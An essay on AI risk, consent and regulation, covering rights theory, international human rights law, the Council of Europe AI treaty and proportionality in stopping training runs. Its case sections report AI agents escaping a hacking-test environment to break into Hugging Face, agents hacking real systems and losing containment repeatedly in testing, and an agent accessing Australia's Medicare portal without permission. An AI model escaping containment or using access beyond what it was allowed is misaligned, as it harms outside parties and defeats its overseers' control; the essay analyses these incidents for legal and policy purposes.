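If people have a right not to be put at risk, the simplest way to respect it would be to ask for their consent. Doctors need the informed consent of each patient. Häggström argues that this rule does not extend to technologies that affect everyone, because a single refusal would stop them. If each of 8 billion people had a veto, nobody could build a railway network, let alone a frontier model. But Hansson thinks a procedure without a veto should not be called informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

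Häggström concludes that developers need collective, democratic consent instead. He would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, and he says that neither condition was met when he wrote. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on democratic theory to make a related argument, that citizens should be able to deliberate about the aims of AI systems that affect them and about how people obtain redress.

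The veto argument rules out universal consent as a general requirement, but individual consent can still matter. McCarthy holds that anyone about to impose a risk should seek the consent of the people affected unless doing so would be unduly onerous. If a developer wanted to test a model on a hospital's live network, for example, it would know whom to ask, and the hospital could refuse without stopping AI research everywhere.

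Collective consent also differs from individual consent, because a woman who votes against a dangerous project and loses has not consented to it. The majority can bind her only if she has reason to accept majority rule on such questions, as Kant thought citizens did. Majority rule is easier to accept when the losing side can win the next election and reverse the decision, which a catastrophe would make impossible. This is a reason to require broader agreement for irreversible risks than for ordinary ones, perhaps a two-thirds majority in a legislature.

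However, Häggström's own standard seems too demanding. Few elections have been decided by road safety, but that doesn't make speed limits illegitimate. A legislature that has openly debated the risks of AI, heard from people who object and voted on a limit has probably done enough, even if most voters elected it because of other issues, such as taxes.

### "Someone else will build it"

Häggström lists this thought among the reasons developers carry on despite knowing the danger. He replies that it explains their conduct but does not excuse it, and compares such developers to people who always put themselves first when everyone would gain from cooperating.

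The developers' argument is sometimes true as a claim about consequences. If one developer held back a model and a rival released an equally dangerous one in its place, holding back would protect nobody. But often the rival will release its model whether or not the developer holds back, and then holding back reduces the total risk. Suppose five developers each plan a release with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one of them stops.

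Even if every abstainer would be replaced, the five together would have imposed the entire risk. Yet each could truthfully say that its own decision made no difference, so the argument implies that none of them wronged the public. A theory of rights should reject that conclusion, just as a hired killer is still to blame when another was waiting to take the job.

Some developers make the better argument that they are more careful than their rivals, so the world is safer if they stay ahead. At most one company can be right about this. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI distrusted Google DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each company also has an enormous stake in the question it is judging. If developers really are racing because they fear careless rivals, they should welcome a public rule that restrains everyone.

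### The cost of delay

Developers also argue that people die when regulators delay models that could improve medicine. Suppose a new model would save 100,000 lives a year, so that delaying it by a year would result in 100,000 deaths. Counting only expected deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of killing 8 billion people by more than 1 in 80,000. Anyone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce that risk by even a tenth of a percentage point should therefore accept the delay, but someone who thinks the risk is only one in a billion to begin with should not.

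A rights theory can take these lost benefits into account, though not always in the way a cost-benefit analysis does. On McCarthy's view, the lives a model would save are part of the good that may justify the risk. On the *ex ante* view, the chance of being saved gives each person who has it a reason to favour the release. Aaronson's argument works best in this form, because if AI lowered everyone's overall chance of dying in a catastrophe, even a cautious person would have reason to want it.

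But the patients do not usually have a claim-right that the developer release its model, just as they had no right to demand that it invent one. A stranger whom the model kills does have a claim against being killed, so a company cannot justify endangering the stranger merely by showing that slightly more patients would live. The patients have a stronger complaint against a law that stops them from buying a treatment from a willing seller, so legislators should count the harm that delay does to patients and explain why the danger to others outweighs it.

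Even if the expected benefits clearly outweighed the expected harms, a developer would not have the authority to take the risk on everyone's behalf, for the same reason that, on Kant's theory, even wise directors could not set the limit alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets and had not agreed to the risk. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep them away from the wider internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models reached some internal data and downloaded private code, and that Anthropic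 and Meta later disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Häggström had described the underlying problem a year earlier. Safety tests are meant to come before deployment, but a developer has to run a model to test it, and running it can itself be dangerous.

OpenAI could not have asked Hugging Face for consent, because it did not expect the models to reach anyone, but that does not make the risk permissible. Under McCarthy's test, the knowledge gained from hacking trials counts as a good, but OpenAI could have gained it with much less danger to outsiders by using a more secure test environment. Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up that environment.

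Compensation also worked poorly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what its models did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that he said a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the desire to fight a long lawsuit against a large developer. If a technology company cannot afford to enforce its rights, an ordinary person probably cannot either.

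OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and commissioned a review from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of those who tried to hold the company accountable for the rest were third parties. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. A public interest group asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The company calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

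California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. The state argues that OpenAI's inadequately secured testing harmed the public and broke a state law on unfair competition, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

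These are allegations, but both lawsuits go beyond compensation for past harm. The public interest group wants to prevent future break-ins, so it is asking the court for protection against a risk. California is acting for a public that includes many people whom the agents could have attacked but did not, and who would have no ordinary claim for damages.

### Who may set the acceptable level of risk

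Any useful limit on catastrophic risk has to cover all developers together, because no single developer controls the total risk. Only a body with authority over all of them can divide the permitted risk among them. For the reasons Kant gave against unilateral judgment, that body should be a legislature that represents the people at risk, or an agency acting within limits that a legislature has set.

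The legislature would have to turn its view of acceptable risk into rules that inspectors can check, such as how securely a developer must isolate a model during hacking tests, because nobody can measure whether a developer has complied with a statutory limit of "2%". Scientists who do not work for the developer should estimate the remaining danger and publish the chance that their estimate is wrong. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. This seems right for catastrophic risks, since the developer knows most about the model and chose to create the danger. Applying the rule to every minor product, however, would bring back Nozick's problem that almost everything is forbidden.

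Before voting, legislators should hear from people with different stakes in the risk, including patients who would lose from delay and people who would bear the danger without using the product. They should also require developers to pay into a fund for victims, so that someone in Hugging Face's position does not need to win a long lawsuit. *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* treats accident law and direct regulation by agencies as separate systems for controlling risks. For the worst risks, only regulation can work, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to sue or collect from a fund.

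A legislature can authorise risks only for the people it represents, but a model that could kill everyone also endangers people abroad who had no vote. Those people's own governments may have a duty to protect them under the international right to life, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI.

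## Human rights law and duties to people in other countries

Most governments have accepted treaties that include a right to life. The right appears in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, and in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A lawyer who relies on either article has to show that the state accepted the treaty and that the text, as courts and expert bodies have interpreted it, covers her client's case. She does not have to settle philosophical disputes about rights, such as whether Kant was right about freedom or Nozick about property.

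Human rights law also gives people ways to bring complaints. The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay compensation, and Chatham House points out that in many parts of the world national courts can give binding rulings against governments. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, hears complaints from individuals against states that have agreed to the procedure, but it cannot enforce its findings.

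These remedies are weakest in the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that its main articles have no direct effect in American courts, and it has not agreed to individual complaints. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Someone injured by an American developer may be able to sue the company under ordinary law but cannot take the United States to an international human rights court for failing to regulate it.

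### What companies are expected to do

Human rights treaties bind states directly but generally reach companies only through national law. The UN Guiding Principles partly fill this gap by setting out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights whether or not local law requires it. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, called this a responsibility rather than a duty because international law generally does not make it binding on companies.

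A company meets this responsibility mainly through due diligence, a process that it repeats as its work changes. For a frontier AI developer, the steps would look like this:

1. **Assess.** The developer identifies the people its work could harm and consults them or their representatives. Before a hacking test, it would have to consider the owners of computers outside the test environment.
2. **Act.** If its own conduct would cause the harm, it stops or changes that conduct. If a customer would cause the harm with its model, the developer uses whatever influence it has over the customer, and may have to close the account.
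3. **Track.** It checks whether these measures worked, partly by asking the people they were meant to protect.
4. **Communicate.** It publishes enough for outsiders to judge its response.
5. **Remedy.** If it has caused or contributed to harm, it helps to put things right, for example through an apology, compensation or a guarantee against repetition.

Under the Principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to undo. A catastrophe caused by AI would rank first on all three measures. The Principles give much less guidance on how much a company should spend to prevent a grave harm that will probably never happen.

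The Principles also leave each company to assess itself. When Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power after the break-in, it was in effect asking for the last of these steps, but the Principles provide no court that could order it. France has turned parts of the process into legal duties for large companies, and the European Union adopted a directive with the same aim in 2024. Without such a law, due diligence is better than nothing, but the company still decides what it owes to the people it endangers, a defect Kant called unilateral judgment.

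### The duty to protect life

A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must also take steps to protect them from being killed by others. Lawyers call the second requirement a positive obligation.

The European Court of Human Rights developed this obligation through cases. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), it held that the police must act when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court held that states must have rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities. Frontier AI is closer to *Öneryıldız* than to *Osman*, because nobody can identify in advance the people a dangerous model would kill.

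In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted the Covenant similarly, saying that states must protect people against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies.

The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden extend this duty to human extinction in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but it is above zero.
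2. Under the right to life, states must take active steps against grave threats to life, including those that private companies create.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and so applies outside environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.
4. The precautionary principle forms part of the duty to protect life, so that duty covers grave threats whose probability is unknown.

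They conclude that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction, even though no treaty mentions that risk.

The premise about private companies has the most support, since it follows from cases like *Öneryıldız*. The premise about extinction has to rest on more than a bare possibility. If any probability above zero were enough, states would have to regulate against every disaster that someone could imagine, including those with the 10⁻³⁰ chance that Häggström was willing to ignore. Supporters of the argument would therefore have to say how much evidence is enough. Druzin and his colleagues offer some evidence by citing a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could lead to a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war, which shows that informed people are worried.

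### Whether precaution is a general principle of law

Governments have written precaution into treaties on the climate, the ozone layer, marine pollution, chemicals and biotechnology. The General Court of the European Union has extended it from the environment to health and consumer safety, and treats it as a general principle of EU law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

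The opposing authorities are at least as strong, and Druzin and his colleagues cite several of them in their own footnotes. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal body considered that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The tribunal's statement about a trend does not refute him, because that case was about seabed mining.

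A rule can also permit a state to take precautions without requiring it to. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a member "may provisionally adopt" protective measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In Hohfeld's terms, the state has a liberty, not a duty. If a government restricted AI imports before anyone had proved them dangerous, precaution might help it answer a trading partner's complaint. It would be much less help to citizens trying to force an unwilling government to impose the restriction.

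Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the principle gives no usable guidance, because regulating and failing to regulate can both cause serious harm. If AI research is delayed, for example, patients who needed a new drug might die. Druzin and his colleagues reply that the benefits of AI do not justify delay when the possible loss is extinction. That is a good answer if the benefits are cheaper goods or even better medicine, but it is weaker if AI might also prevent some other catastrophe, as Scott Aaronson believes, because both delaying and proceeding would then risk extinction.

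The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, refers only to "cost-effective" measures. So even a government that accepts the principle has to compare what different safeguards cost and how much they achieve.

### Whether the duty reaches risks of unknown probability

The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required states to act on incomplete evidence. *Tătar v Romania* (2009) concerned a father and son who lived near a gold mine that used cyanide. They could not prove that the mine had worsened the son's asthma, but the court held that Romania had breached their right to private and family life by failing to assess the danger properly. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025), which concerned people living among illegally dumped and burned toxic waste near Naples, the court held that uncertainty about the waste's effects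 on a particular applicant's health did not remove Italy's duty to protect life.

In both cases, though, everyone knew the substances were poisonous, and the doubt was about what they had done to particular people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* itself places extinction by AI in a different category, where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. A court would have to go well beyond the pollution cases to find a duty there. No court has done so yet, though one might, since waiting for proof of extinction makes no sense.

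The argument is stronger if it starts with smaller harms. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, no government can easily claim that an AI agent's escape from a test is unforeseeable. If an escaped agent could reach a hospital network or a power grid, the risk to life would be much closer to the risks courts already recognise. That would support a duty to regulate how developers isolate their models during dangerous tests, even if a judge rejected everything Druzin and his colleagues say about extinction.

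Even if the duty were proved, it would still be unclear what a state has to do. International courts usually allow governments a wide choice of methods, so a licence, compulsory insurance or outside audits might all be acceptable. Druzin and his colleagues also hope that a recognised duty would help states escape an arms race in which none wants to slow down alone. A state that ignored the duty would lose some reputation, but it is doubtful that this would outweigh a military or commercial advantage. A government that complied would still need to know that its rivals were doing the same.

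### The Council of Europe's treaty

States have also begun to write new law for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's members had negotiated for two years with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States.

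The treaty requires governments to take measures that match the severity and probability of the harm, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. They must protect elections and democratic institutions, and provide for transparency and oversight. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects should have effective procedural safeguards. But Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* describes the treaty's language as mostly encouragement rather than precise legal rights. For example, governments must only "seek to ensure", where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

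The Council of Europe's AI treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles or address the risks by other appropriate means. Governments that choose other means must still act consistently with the treaty's purpose, so The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* is slightly too harsh in calling this a get-out clause for the private sector. But Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also expects the exemption of most private activity to limit what the treaty achieves. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which states negotiated it.

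According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them. The EU's declaration does not mention companies that are still training a model.

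The treaty has a similar gap, because it does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A hacking test that might spread to other people's computers should meet that condition, but someone has to recognise the danger before the test begins. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect their other human rights obligations. A model that a developer trains for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the treaty.

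These duties do not yet fully bind anyone, because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification.

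The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 countries has signed the treaty separately. The three ratifications needed from member states will therefore probably have to come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. According to LexBlog, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if the four remaining ratifications had arrived at the end of October 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

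The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law". As Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, the treaty has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal, because governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights without yet having to change much at home. A signature has some legal effect, since a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies. Portfolio suggests that governments may hesitate partly because the treaty would create a conference of its parties, which could not punish anyone but would monitor how governments carried out the treaty. The conference's interpretations might gradually limit governments' freedom to make their own rules.

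### Individual claims and harm to everyone

Before the treaty existed, Chatham House argued for human rights as the basis of AI governance. It said governments were too divided to agree on new international rules and should apply the ones they had. The slow ratification of the treaty supports part of that argument. Every state has ratified some of the main human rights treaties, whereas companies, governments and others have published their own principles of AI ethics. Many of those documents do not mention human rights. Among those that do, only about 15% use them as a framework.

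Human rights law also has decades of practice in resolving conflicts between rights and other interests. For example, campaigners often say that facial recognition is contrary to human rights. Chatham House responds that the usual mass collection of faces may be unlawful, but that the law could allow a properly limited system where there are good security reasons for it. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly. However, Chatham House also praises human rights for being clear, and it is hard for them to be both very clear and very flexible. A right whose meaning a court may adjust in five years would give little help to a developer deciding today whether it may run a particular test.

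A more serious objection is that human rights law is built around individual victims. Typically, one person complains that a state has wronged her, and a court compares her treatment with the text of the law. But AI may cause harm that is spread thinly across a whole society, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people see and read. And if a model slightly raises everyone's risk of death, no one has a stronger complaint than anyone else.

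Some policymakers have proposed group rights in response, such as a collective interest in how companies handle data about a minority. Chatham House thinks this would be rash because group rights might displace individual ones, and existing law can protect groups through its rules against discrimination and through impact assessments that consider everyone affected, including those who never complain. But it accepts that groups might be given more power to enforce rights their members already have.

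The European court faced the same difficulty in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), in which older Swiss women argued that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the complaints of four individual women because climate change had not affected them severely enough to set them apart from the rest of the population. But it allowed their association to sue, and held that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life by failing to set adequate rules on emissions.

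An association of people at risk from AI might bring a similar case against a European government, but it would be harder to win. The judges in the climate case could rely on broad scientific agreement about the cause, the size of the harm and what states needed to do, and there is no such agreement about AI. The objection therefore weakens the case for relying on lawsuits much more than the case for using human rights as standards for legislators and regulators, who can act before there is a victim.

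### The Medicare portal

About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States and has no say in how that country regulates its AI developers. In Australia, for example, an OpenAI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing took up the matter in October 2026. Australia's parliament can question a company publicly at a hearing, and it could also pass a law requiring every company that sells AI services in Australia to report such incidents quickly and pay for the damage. But it has no authority to inspect a developer's computers in California, and the officials who do have that authority answer to American voters.

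Human rights law offers Australians only limited help. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state must regulate companies based on its territory when their activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. This principle would cover patient deaths caused by an agent disrupting a hospital's records, at least if the government could have foreseen them. But the United States has long denied that its duties under the Covenant extend beyond its territory. The European court is also cautious. Six young people from Portugal complained to it in 2020 about the emissions of their own country and 32 others, and in 2024 it held that the other 32 had no human rights obligations towards them.

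Australia's government could instead complain on its own behalf. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Australia would have to show what the American government knew, which is difficult when a private company's model acts without instructions. It would also need American consent, because the court can only decide disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction.

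### Kant's league of states

Kant thought that states without a common law are in much the same position as people without a state. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he observes that each state judges its own cause, and that when states disagree, war decides the matter without showing who was right. His solution has three parts. Each state should have a republican constitution, by which he means representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. States should join a federation of free states, which he calls the right of nations. Individuals should have certain rights when they deal with foreign peoples, which he calls cosmopolitan right.

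Kant's "federation" is a league that keeps the peace but cannot force its members to obey, so it is looser than the word now suggests. He admits that a world republic, with public laws that states could be compelled to follow, would be more rational, but he accepts the league as a substitute because states do not want such a republic. He also fears that one power absorbing all the others would produce a "soulless despotism" that would eventually collapse into anarchy. The Doctrine of Right describes a congress of states that any member may leave.

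The league looks inconsistent with the rest of Kant's theory. He tells individuals that good intentions are not enough and that they may compel one another to enter a common legal order, yet he lets states rely on promises. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that a league whose members can leave at will is held together only by their consciences. Pauline Kleingeld, a Kant scholar, defends Kant by treating the league as a first step towards a stronger federation that states must join voluntarily. A state already has its own laws and courts, which outsiders might destroy by forcing it into a larger union. Rawls took a different position, agreeing with Kant's warning about a world government and rejecting one even as a distant aim.

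Kleingeld's reading makes the best sense of the theory because it explains why compelling a state differs from compelling a person, without implying that a league solves the whole problem. Following it would still leave the public exposed until the voluntary stage ends. The two models would work roughly as follows for an international body on AI.

| Issue | A league | A federation with coercive powers |
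|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Governments agree on common standards and each enforces them at home. | A common legislature or council makes rules that bind every member. |
| A suspected breach | Members exchange reports and discuss them. | Inspectors may enter a developer's premises, and a court decides the dispute. |
| A member that refuses | It can leave. | The federation can impose penalties, or order a shutdown. |
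| Main danger | A race resumes when one large member withdraws. | No outside power can restrain the federation if it abuses its authority. |

A league would be enough for some purposes. If an AI agent escapes from a test in one country, a duty to warn the others within hours would help all of them, and few governments would have a reason to cheat. A league would be much less reliable for limiting training, because a state that secretly broke the rules could gain a large advantage.

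The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament has called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. That model lies between a league and a federation, because international inspectors check civilian nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but a state can withdraw, as North Korea announced it would in 2003.

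The nuclear treaty is also unequal, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire any. An AI treaty on the same pattern might let the United States and China keep training frontier models and forbid everyone else to start. Kant's idea of equality counts against that arrangement unless the privileged states also accept limits and the other states get some control over how the privilege is used. The later treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone avoids this inequality, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Loop predicts that attempts at a binding UN treaty on AI will meet similar resistance.

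Kant also wanted every state to have a representative government, partly because citizens who would suffer from a war will be slow to start one. An AI treaty would need to include China to cover all the main countries that build frontier models, but China's citizens would not have chosen their delegation in free elections. On Kant's premises, such a treaty would have less authority to represent everyone than one between representative states, but it would still be better than leaving each government to judge its own case.

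### Visitors and conquerors

Kant limits cosmopolitan right to hospitality, which is a stranger's right not to be treated as an enemy merely for arriving in someone else's country. The inhabitants may turn him away if doing so will not cause his death. He may offer to trade, but he has no right to stay. Kant's basis for this right is that the earth is a sphere, so people cannot spread out forever and must eventually put up with one another.

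He used the idea mainly to criticize Europeans. He complained that their trading states treated visiting a foreign people as the same as conquering it. In India they brought in soldiers on the pretext of setting up trading posts. He thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such visitors.

By analogy, a developer may offer its model to Australians, and Australia may refuse it or impose conditions. An agent that enters a Medicare portal without permission goes beyond offering to trade. This access would wrong Australians even if it damaged nothing, because the right protects their control over who comes in. Under Kant's theory, the developer would be responsible because it set the agent to work, and a lack of hostile intent would not fully excuse it.

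But hospitality protects people only at their own border. It does not help them if a model that stays in a foreign data centre gives a terrorist instructions for making a pathogen that may later reach them. To guard against that danger, they need some influence over the rules in the developer's country. An American licensing agency could give them a little by accepting objections from foreign governments and patients' associations, answering them in its published reasons, and warning other countries promptly about escapes. These steps would not give people abroad a vote, but they would require no new treaty and would make the agency consider people it could otherwise ignore.

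## What regulators may not do to developers

An American agency that listened to people abroad could still wrong the companies it regulates. If its director withdrew a developer's licence the morning after reading an essay in which the company's chief executive criticised the government, the decision would not reflect any change in how dangerous the company's models were. The Kantian objection to developers deciding alone what others must accept also applies to the director, because holding public office does not turn one person's judgment into law.

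This is true even if a company has only the rights the law gives it, because an official who can close it at will also has power over its staff, owners and users. The official could, for instance, demand users' conversations in exchange for letting the company stay open.

### Authority, notice and a hearing

A regulator needs a legal basis for each power it uses, however good its purpose. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. A consumer protection agency that used its general powers to halt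 a frontier training run would probably lose in court, even if the run was dangerous.

Rules must also exist before officials enforce them. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including keeping rules secret, applying them to past conduct and changing them so often that nobody can follow them. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the Federal Communications Commission's decisions against broadcasters for brief swearing and nudity, because the agency had tightened its policy after the broadcasts.

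Fuller's warning against frequent changes is hard to follow for AI, since a rule that never changes will soon address the wrong dangers. A legislature can partly solve this by writing a stable duty into the statute, such as keeping models contained during hacking tests, and letting an agency update the technical standard with a few months' notice. The rule should also apply to every developer in the same position. The US Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing a named party without a trial.

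A company that receives an order also needs a chance to answer the evidence before someone who did not bring the case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine someone for fraud, that person is entitled to a jury trial, so the agency cannot try the case before an in-house judge. Regulators can still use internal appeals to correct mistakes quickly, provided that a court makes the final decision.

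### Stopping a training run

A regulator with clear authority and fair procedures can still do more than it should. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere check for this with the four-step proportionality test. The measure must have a legitimate aim, it must help achieve that aim (suitability), no milder measure can achieve it as well (necessity), and the benefit must justify the burden (fair balance).

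In 1958, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule under which Bavaria had refused to license a new pharmacy because the area already had enough. Bavaria argued that fierce competition would make pharmacists careless. The court agreed that protecting health was a proper aim, but found that the state could pursue it by regulating the making and sale of medicines directly.

Suppose a developer is two-thirds of the way through a training run when a test shows that the unfinished model can break out of its test environment. A regulator orders a 90-day stop. The developer's 100,000 chips would each rent for $2 an hour, so leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or $432 million in all. The developer can later resume training from a saved copy, so it doesn't lose the work already done.

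The legitimate aim is to prevent mass casualties, and the statute should name it. A court would also need evidence that this was the regulator's real aim. Emails about teaching the company a lesson, or a decision to ignore a rival with the same test result, would suggest otherwise.

To show suitability, the regulator needs evidence that the danger arises during training, for example because developers test unfinished models on computers that can reach the internet. If the only danger came from customers using the finished model, stopping the training run would add little to a ban on release. A measure can be suitable even if it removes only part of a danger, so the developer's argument that a foreign rival will build the same model anyway would weaken the case for the order but not defeat it.

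Necessity requires a comparison with milder measures. The figures below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Measure | Cost to the developer over 90 days | Chance of a catastrophe in that time |
|---|---|---|
| No action | None | 10 in 10,000 |
| Weekly reports of test results | $1 million | 9 in 10,000 |
| An outside audit of security | $10 million | 5 in 10,000 |
| Conditional approval, with tighter isolation and a test at each stage | $40 million | 1 in 10,000 |
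| A complete stop | $432 million | None |

The regulator learns about a danger from reports, but reports do not remove it. Auditors find weaknesses that the developer may then fix. Conditional approval has nearly the same effect as a stop at less than a tenth of the cost. A court choosing among these measures would want to know how well the isolation has worked, whether outsiders have tried to break it, and whether the developer has kept its earlier promises.

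However, if a milder measure must be exactly as effective as a complete stop, the necessity step can never rule out the stop, because nothing else reduces the risk to zero. Courts can avoid this by asking whether a milder measure is effective enough, and considering the remaining difference in effectiveness at the last step.

The stop costs $392 million more than conditional approval and removes the last 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, that extra money saves one expected life, and the stop looks excessive. If it would kill all 8 billion people, the money saves 800,000 expected lives, at less than $500 each. Whether the stop is justified therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be, and that is the question with the weakest evidence.

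Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist who defends proportionality, adds that the more serious an interference with a right is, the more certain its factual basis must be. A plausible worry could justify a duty to report, but a 90-day stop should rest on a test result that independent experts have repeated. A one-week stop while they repeat it needs much less evidence.

American courts first decide what kind of right is at stake, which determines how closely they examine the law. They nearly always uphold an economic regulation, which needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. They usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content, since such a law usually has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A developer in the United States therefore has a strong incentive to argue that training a model is speech, whereas under proportionality the argument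 would be mainly about evidence. American courts can also set aside an agency's order as arbitrary if it doesn't rest on reasons and evidence.

### Speech

American courts first considered whether code is speech when the government required a licence to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals panel held that source code is expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

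*Corley* seems the best guide to frontier models, because nobody reads billions of model weights for their meaning the way programmers read source code to learn from one another. A limit on training imposed because of what the model could do to computer networks would resemble the DVD order in that case. A ban on models that criticise the president would count as a restriction on speech under any of these decisions.

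Courts have said less about model output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

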